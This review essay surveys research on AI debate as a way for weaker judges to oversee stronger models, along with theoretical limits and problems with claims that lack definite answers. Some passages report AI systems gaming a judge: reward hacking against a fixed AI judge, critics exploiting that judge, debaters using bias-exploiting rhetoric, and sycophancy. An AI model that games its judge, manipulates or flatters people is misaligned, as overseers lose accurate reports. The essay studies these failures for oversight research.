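*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) replaced the digits with science-fiction stories and the classifier with people. Nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them undergraduates on its debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the correct answer from two options in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, though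 the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the average story.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a third of them, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after a change of mind, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's latest reasoning. The experiment's main weakness is that it was small and loosely controlled. Six of the nineteen participants were on the research team, and the consultancies started months after the debates. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate lost its advantage (judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy), partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

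In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a clearer result from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Their strongest debater drafted each argument 16 times, and another model picked the most persuasive draft. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. AI judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time under the same conditions. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference.

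These results depend on quotations that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a liar could invent a different story. The advantage also shrinks when nothing is hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that researchers who extended these tests to mathematics, coding and logic in 2024 found smaller gains for debate over consultancy.

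### Judges who start with an opinion

Novices often have opinions before they hear an expert, unlike judges asked about a story they cannot read, who have no reason to prefer either answer at first. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after a session with AI advisers that had access to relevant sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but changed little with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

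When a consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge kept the right answer only 49% of the time. This explains the paper's most striking figure, a 15.2% benefit from debate for people with mainstream views, because that benefit is measured against consultancy. Relative to their first answers, debate raised these judges' accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 7.5 points. Among sceptics, the advantage of debate over consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

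*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In each experiment, about half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three short turns each, and each participant judged only one question.

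| Experiment | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |

Only the second row shows a statistically reliable change between the two columns, and even that is weaker evidence than it looks because the group started below 50%. Judges who abandoned their opinions and guessed would also have improved, from 41% to 50%. The final gap between debate and consultancy is nine points. Between groups of about 92 and 80 people, the sizes the percentages imply, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them.

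Discussion added almost nothing, since people in the fourth experiment had already reached 63.0% accuracy before they talked. Voting did better than discussion. When the researchers grouped the judges' separate verdicts and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Confidence was a useful but imperfect guide, as judges who felt at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time.

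### AI judges with planted beliefs

The same study repeated the debates with AI judges. Without a planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate could add little.

The researchers then told some judges to hold a true general belief and others to hold a false one. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate slightly widened the gap between the two groups. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among judges with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% among those with false ones. This fits the hypothesis that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies. However, the instructions told the judges both to answer from an assigned viewpoint and to revise it for good reasons, so some may have only been acting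 out that viewpoint. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on average under similar instructions.

Panels of AI judges were mostly disappointing. Seven copies of one model did no better than three, and making three copies agree on a verdict lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Discussion did raise accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, but the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personas.

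### Slanted arguments in detective stories

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, both debaters argued under the same rules, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gave one side an unfair advantage. The study had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device meant to exploit a known bias in human judgement, such as the tendency to trust longer arguments. That side accused the true culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a culprit. The study compared the choices of people who read a debate with the device to those of people who read a version of the same debate without it.

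The devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side with an even chance of winning without them would therefore win about 59% of the time with them. None of the four kinds of device had a reliable effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only slanted debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary slanted arguments may have less effect.

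People who correctly identified the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a slant may protect a judge, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. However, the order was fixed within each story, with the true side first in two stories and second in the other two, so two of the stories may have been easier. The two figures average 52%, barely better than chance. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, so the experiment can't show whether the debates helped.

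### Judges who can see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from the judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. A stronger AI model proposed an answer, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. Neither debater had to argue for something it believed was false, so this was a fairer comparison than ordinary consultancy.

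Judges were scored on how well they recognised right and wrong answers, with equal weight given to each. The critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no reliable difference in the other two. In the three that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In one of the other two, the judge started to rely on what the critic said, and the share of its correct verdicts in which it did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

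Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and in one of them a simpler prompt halved the gain. Still, the two conditions make sense for people too. A second opinion does little for a patient if the second doctor knows no more than the patient, or if the patient accepts every objection without checking it.

Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, verdicts based only on the opening statements matched those based on the full debate 94–99% of the time.

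### Debaters trained to win

In all the experiments with people as judges, the AI debaters followed instructions or picked the best of several drafts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, instead trained one model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, judged the results without an answer key. The researchers compared this method with the same training without a critic.

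Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two-point difference in the peaks, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The researchers had to limit the length of critiques to stop the critic from exploiting the judge, and this limit sometimes kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. All the problems had answers that a computer could check, and the researchers don't fully understand why debate kept the judge reliable.

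### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what the judges lacked. In the story experiments, judges couldn't see the text but could have understood it. People with unlimited time to read it answer about 90% of questions about it correctly, so a genuine quotation can settle a question. These judges resemble the verifier in the theorems, who can follow any step but can't go through them all. Someone judging a claim about a virus or a new technology, however, may see the right quotation and not know what follows from it. Human judges reached 84–88% accuracy in the debates about stories, but only 70% in those about Covid-19 and 58% in those about technology.

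Prior beliefs probably explain some of that difference, since a debate on a familiar controversy has to change minds as well as inform them, but they can't explain all of it. In the technology experiments, people who started out less confident seemed to gain more, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* suggests that debate works best when the gap in capability between judge and debaters is moderate, because a judge close to the debaters has little to learn and a very weak one can't evaluate their arguments. GPT-5.2 gained from debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters and the small open models too far from them. But the human judges also gained, even though they were presumably further from the debaters than most of the AI judges. Elasky and colleagues' explanation seems better, since what a judge can check need not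 depend on its overall capability.

Whether stronger debaters help judges find the truth depends on how they become more persuasive. In Khan and colleagues' debates, debaters could do this by finding better quotations from the story, which has more of them for the right answer. In the detective debates, the devices worked by changing how the argument was presented, which a liar can do just as easily. Training to win rewards both methods, so what a debater learns depends on the rules and the judge.

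### Which assumptions the experiments test

The pixel game is the best test of what happens when debaters play almost perfectly. Michael and colleagues show how imperfect play can lead to wrong judgments. Honest debaters missed important evidence in nearly half of the debates that judges got wrong. Khan and colleagues examine what happens as debaters get better at winning, as does *Debate Training*.

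Rahman and colleagues, *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, Liu and colleagues, and Elasky and colleagues mainly test the assumption of a perfect judge. Their judges made many mistakes, but they ruled on whole debates, not just on the last disputed step. The physics debates of 2019 and 2020 did narrow disputes to a single step, but they did not measure accuracy systematically. None of these experiments measured how accuracy on whole debates relates to accuracy on single steps, so a judge who is right about 58% of whole debates might be right about 99% of well-chosen single steps, or might do no better on them.

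Most of the studies guarantee an honest side by assigning it. Elasky and colleagues and *Debate Training* don't assign a true and a false answer, but both rely on a capable critic. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses more natural disagreements. It keeps only questions on which two expert models disagree before anyone assigns them sides, then compares debate with a format in which the models look for the answer together.

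None of these studies tests the long debates that the theorem needs to reach PSPACE. Elasky and colleagues got almost the whole benefit from one answer and one objection, a format that in theory reaches only the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The experiments also don't show how debate performs when no one can check the answer independently, because researchers need questions with known answers to score the judges.

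## Claims without a definite truth value

The theorems depend on definite answers as much as the experiments do. In complexity theory, a *language* is a set of strings of symbols, and answering a yes-or-no question means deciding whether a particular string belongs to that set. The claim "there are six primes up to 16" becomes the pair (16, 6), and it is true because that pair is in the set of correct pairs. Every string is either in the set or outside it. Zhang and colleagues allow for a verifier who makes mistakes, but even they consider only statements that some procedure could determine to be true or false.

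Goldman shares this assumption, because he defines experts by their true and false beliefs. He also allows a weaker sense of "expert" for someone who is largely wrong about the field's main questions but knows the evidence and what leading researchers think of it. That person still needs true beliefs about the evidence and the researchers' opinions.

A debate doesn't reveal when its question has no true answer. If the judge must always name a winner and the verdict depends only on the transcript, working backwards from the end, as before, shows that one of the debaters has a winning strategy for every question, including "Is Tuesday heavier than green?" Any such judge therefore divides all claims into those that Alice can win and those that she can't. DEBATE = PSPACE guarantees only that for each set in PSPACE, *some* judge would divide the claims correctly, not that a particular judge does.

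### Ambiguous wording

A surgeon's claim that an operation "works 95% of the time" could mean that 95% of patients survive it or that 95% lose their pain. A protocol could establish one of these while the patient relies on the other.

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem when they chose physics questions for their debates. Several questions looked promising until the team tried to argue for the wrong answer and found a reasonable case for it. One puzzle they kept is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The level stays the same in fresh water but rises slightly in seawater, because meltwater is less dense than seawater.

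Barnes and Christiano describe a remedy, a "question-definer" whom the debaters can ask what the problem means. This person knows about as much physics as the judge and sees neither the debate nor the answer, so they cannot favour either side. The remedy takes some time, and the definer may choose a reading other than the one the novice needs. Patients can avoid this by asking what "works" means before they hear any arguments. Cross-examination deals with debaters who shift the meaning of their own statements.

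### Vague thresholds and promise problems

A contract clause that 95% of readers understand is clear, and one that 20% understand isn't. If 70% understand it, there may be no right answer about whether it's clear. We could set the threshold at 70%, but then the judge would have to distinguish 69.9% from 70.1%, even though that difference doesn't matter.

Complexity theorists have a better device, the *promise problem*, which requires a "yes" for some inputs, a "no" for others, and nothing for the rest. Suppose a clause counts as clear if at least 90% of readers understand it and as unclear if at most 50% do. A judge who tests a clause on 25 random readers, and accepts it if at least 18 understand it, will misjudge a clear or unclear clause at most about 2% of the time. If the thresholds are 71% and 69% instead, the same reliability takes about 8,500 readers. With no gap between the thresholds,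 no fixed number of readers is enough, because the true share could be arbitrarily close to the line.

Arthur's test for graphs without symmetries relies on a gap like this. It can distinguish a set of 2 × *n*! graphs from one of *n*!, but wouldn't reliably classify a set with a size in between.

The protocol doesn't check whether the promise holds. If 70% of readers understand the clause, for example, the judge accepts it 51% of the time, and the verdict looks the same as a reliable one. Repeating the test with fresh readers would reveal the problem, because the verdicts would keep disagreeing. But a novice who sees only one verdict can't tell whether it is reliable, and a dishonest expert who chooses the questions can pick ones for which the promise fails.

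### Asking which answer is better

Barnes and Christiano give the example "The King of France is bald". Since France has no king, Bertrand Russell considered such sentences false, while P. F. Strawson thought they were neither true nor false. "The King of France has a full head of hair" has the same problem, so if Alice defends one sentence and Bob the other, the judge has to choose between two bad answers. Questions for experts can also rest on a false assumption. "Is the gene for left-handedness dominant?" presupposes that there is one such gene, when many genes contribute.

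They solve this by having debaters argue over which answer to a question is *better* and letting them propose alternatives to each other's answers. "No single gene determines handedness" then beats both "yes" and "no". Under the team's 2019 rules, the judge similarly decided whether a claim with an objection attached was "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone.

Debate works well on questions without a definite true answer if the judge can rank the answers. Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge who can compare any two holiday destinations, in which case a debate of two statements finds the best one. Alice, who speaks first, has to name the best destination, because otherwise Bob will name a better one. But suppose the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Alaska to Crete and Crete to Bali. Bob can then beat any choice Alice makes because he speaks second.

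The winning answer may also be only the best of a poor selection, and which answer is better depends on the purpose. "About 3" is a good answer for a child who asks for the value of π but a bad one for an engineer. The remedy for failed presuppositions therefore involves a value judgement.

### Forecasts and scoring rules

An engineer says that a bridge has a 98% chance of surviving the winter. The bridge will stand or fall, but neither outcome makes the forecast true or false.

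Barnes and Christiano noticed that debaters have a reason to exaggerate if the winner is whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome. Suppose the honest probability of a claim is 98%, and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

The solution is to score debaters with a *proper scoring rule* and train them to maximise their average score. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) explains that under a *strictly* proper rule, forecasters get their highest expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. One such rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

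| Forecast | Score if the claim is true (98% of cases) | Score if it is false (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 98% | −0.0202 | −3.91 | −0.098 |
| Dishonest: 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.21 | −0.184 |

The dishonest debater still scores higher in 98 of 100 cases, but by only 0.02 in each, and scores 5.3 lower in each of the other two.

Brier's rule, which penalises the squared error, is also strictly proper but hardly distinguishes these two forecasts. The average penalty is 0.0392 for the honest one and 0.0400 for the dishonest one. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to an expert who says 100% and is wrong, which no later forecasts can offset.

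Forecasts about related claims must account for how the claims depend on each other. Suppose Bob knows that exactly one of Alice's two claims is false, but not which. If he gives each a 50% chance of being true, he seems to allow a 25% chance that both are. Barnes and Christiano therefore have both debaters assume that Alice's earlier answers are correct when they assess her next one. Bob then gives her first claim a 50% chance and, assuming it is true, her second a 0% chance.

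A scoring rule can take the place of a soundness guarantee. In *rational interactive proofs*, which Azar and Micali introduced, the prover wants only to maximise its expected payment. Suppose Merlin reports what share of a control panel's 2¹⁰⁰ settings are dangerous, and Arthur tests one random setting and pays him by Brier's rule. Merlin earns most on average if his figure is exactly right. But an error of a single setting lowers his expected payment by only about 10⁻⁶⁰ units, so he has little incentive to count carefully. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (2023) defines a measure of this gap in expected payment between the best message and the next best.

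Scoring rules have two other limitations. They reward honesty only on average, so a patient with a single forecast can't tell from its score whether it was honest. They also require either an observed outcome or, as in the physics debates, the judge's own probability in its place.

### Mixed evidence

The claim "the studies, taken together, support this drug" is a judgement about how much weight to give each study. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses an agreed rule for combining the studies, which gives the claim a definite truth value, but the debate then settles only what that rule implies.

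A finely balanced claim also loses under those rules, even if it is true. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support the drug, Alice would do better to claim that the evidence is mixed, with between 40 and 60 papers in support. It would take 11 errors in the same direction to refute that, so the sensitivity falls from 50 to 9. "Mixed" is easier to defend than "just barely yes", but less helpful to a patient deciding whether to take the drug.

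### Arguing that a question can't be settled

The reward that Irving and colleagues propose for justified ignorance can also cover questions with no definite answer. Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets.

The test is stricter when the problem is a lack of time. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating who wins a board game, and the debate has room for only 100 moves. Alice says the game will last longer than that. They then play the game, and Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question can be settled. Otherwise, Alice has justified her admission that the game would not finish in time.

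A forecast of 50% implies that there is a fact to be uncertain about, so it can't express that a claim has no definite truth value. It suits a coin that has landed where nobody can see it, but giving Bali a 50% chance of being the better holiday implies that there is a fact about which holiday is better.

It is hard to decide how easy it should be for debaters to admit ignorance. If it is too easy, they will do so about everything and the judge will learn nothing, but if it is too hard, they will have to pick a side when they shouldn't. Irving and colleagues point out that only the first mistake is easy to notice. Dishonest experts can also exploit the option, since a company whose product harms people may only need to persuade the public that the science is unsettled.

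### Value judgements

Suppose an operation gives a patient a 60% chance of walking without pain and a 5% risk of dying. Surgeons can defend both figures, but they don't determine whether the operation is worth it. Anna would accept a risk of up to 10% for that benefit, and Ben would accept no more than 2%. A debate about whether the operation is worthwhile will end in "yes" if Anna is the judge and "no" if Ben is, even if the debaters play perfectly and neither judge makes a mistake.

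When a person's judgement serves as the oracle, their answers help determine which claims belong to the set, so using a different person can change the set. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal work on debate and on single-prover protocols treats human judgements as defining what is correct. Completeness and soundness then guarantee only that the protocol finds what this person would conclude if they could apply their judgement to every step.

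Arguably, nobody should ask for more. The decision is Anna's, and the alternative is to rely on somebody else's values, probably the surgeon's. Her conclusion may also be better than her first reaction, because the debaters can point out things she has missed. If there are no moral facts beyond what people would endorse on reflection, a protocol that finds what they would endorse leaves nothing out.

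One objection to letting the judge's opinion define the truth of such claims is that it replaces truth with endorsement. A judge in 1800 who saw nothing wrong with slavery might have kept that opinion even after the best possible debate. The protocol would then have returned "slavery is permissible" while meeting all its guarantees, and most people today would call that answer false. If a judge's opinion defined truth in general, 91 (7 × 13) would be prime for any judge who thought so, and judges could have no blind spots.

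Each view seems right about some claims. Anna's endorsement settles whether a holiday suits her and mostly settles whether an operation is worth the risk to her, but not whether 91 is prime. Whether a clause is clear falls in between, because "clear" means clear to readers, but no single reader sets the standard. When a decision affects other people, one judge's endorsement seems insufficient even if there are no moral facts, because the others have had no say. A panel could give them a say, but it would still only report what its members endorse.

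Irving and colleagues seem to want more than endorsement. They ask whether a debate could lead people to give up "initially wrong moral sentiments", which makes sense only if a sentiment can be wrong. They suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and checking whether longer debates reduce the bias. Researchers could do this without knowing the right answers if they could detect bias another way, such as by changing the name of the accused and seeing whether the verdict changes.

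What a person would endorse is also not fully definite, because it can depend partly on when the debate stops. In the holiday debate, the judge prefers Bali after two statements. Alice then says the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which favours Alaska, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, which favours Bali again.

Separating the facts from the values partly solves this problem. The surgeons could debate whether the risk of death is below 10%, and Anna could decide whether that is low enough. But this leaves the hardest part to the novice, and experts often use words that mix facts with values. A surgeon who calls an operation "safe" is saying that its risk is acceptable, and a patient may not notice that this includes a value judgement.

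Experiments can't easily show whether debate helps with such questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, so it couldn't measure how often judges were right. It found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. That is a mildly encouraging sign that debate rewards sincerity, but the debaters' beliefs may be no better than anyone else's. The paper also warns that poor training signals on subjective questions could amplify bias or *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Rewarding an AI system for winning a judge's endorsement seems likely to encourage sycophancy unless the other debater can expose it.

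### Defining experts without truth

If some of the questions we ask experts have no true answers, we may need a definition of "expert" that doesn't depend on truth. Quast (2016), in *Expertise*, describes an expert as an authority who is responsible for some difficult service to others and competent to perform it reliably. Quast objects to definitions based on true beliefs because beliefs are hard to count, and many of those counted might be irrelevant. The service definition suits a financial planner, whose clients may want help with a decision more than they want facts.

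Croce argues in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* that helping laypeople is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an expert. A brilliant chemist may be unable to explain anything to anyone, and a grandmother can teach a child how fish breathe without being an expert. Croce instead defines experts by their ability to contribute to progress in their field, which takes understanding as well as true beliefs. In one example, a ski instructor called Denny memorises the answers to all 10,000 questions from which a physiology exam draws 100. Denny has more true beliefs about physiology than most people, but couldn't answer a new question. He would also fool any verifier who drew questions from that list.

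Grundmann rejects both alternatives because an expert who can no longer speak or write after a stroke may be unable to help laypeople or colleagues, and because mathematicians have advanced biology without being experts in it. Grundmann's own definition requires experts to have more evidence than most people, to reason better from it, and to be competent enough as a result.

All of these definitions still rely on truth to some degree. Croce's experts contribute "true answers" to disputed questions, Quast's must perform their service accurately, and Grundmann's must form many beliefs reliably. A service definition could avoid truth by measuring only whether clients are satisfied, but then a faith healer with satisfied patients would be a medical expert. *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (2025) opposes a related proposal by Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, who hold that people have expert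 authority only if the public regards them as experts, which implies that a virologist who is right but whom nobody believes has no authority.

If there are moral truths, and some people know them better than others, novices still have to find those people. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field a "cognitive island" when only experts can evaluate its experts, because novices have no test of their own and no connected field supplies one. Ethics may well be such an island. A heart patient can at least find out how many of a surgeon's patients survived, but someone who chooses a moral adviser by checking whether the advice sounds right is relying on the same judgement they hoped the adviser would improve.
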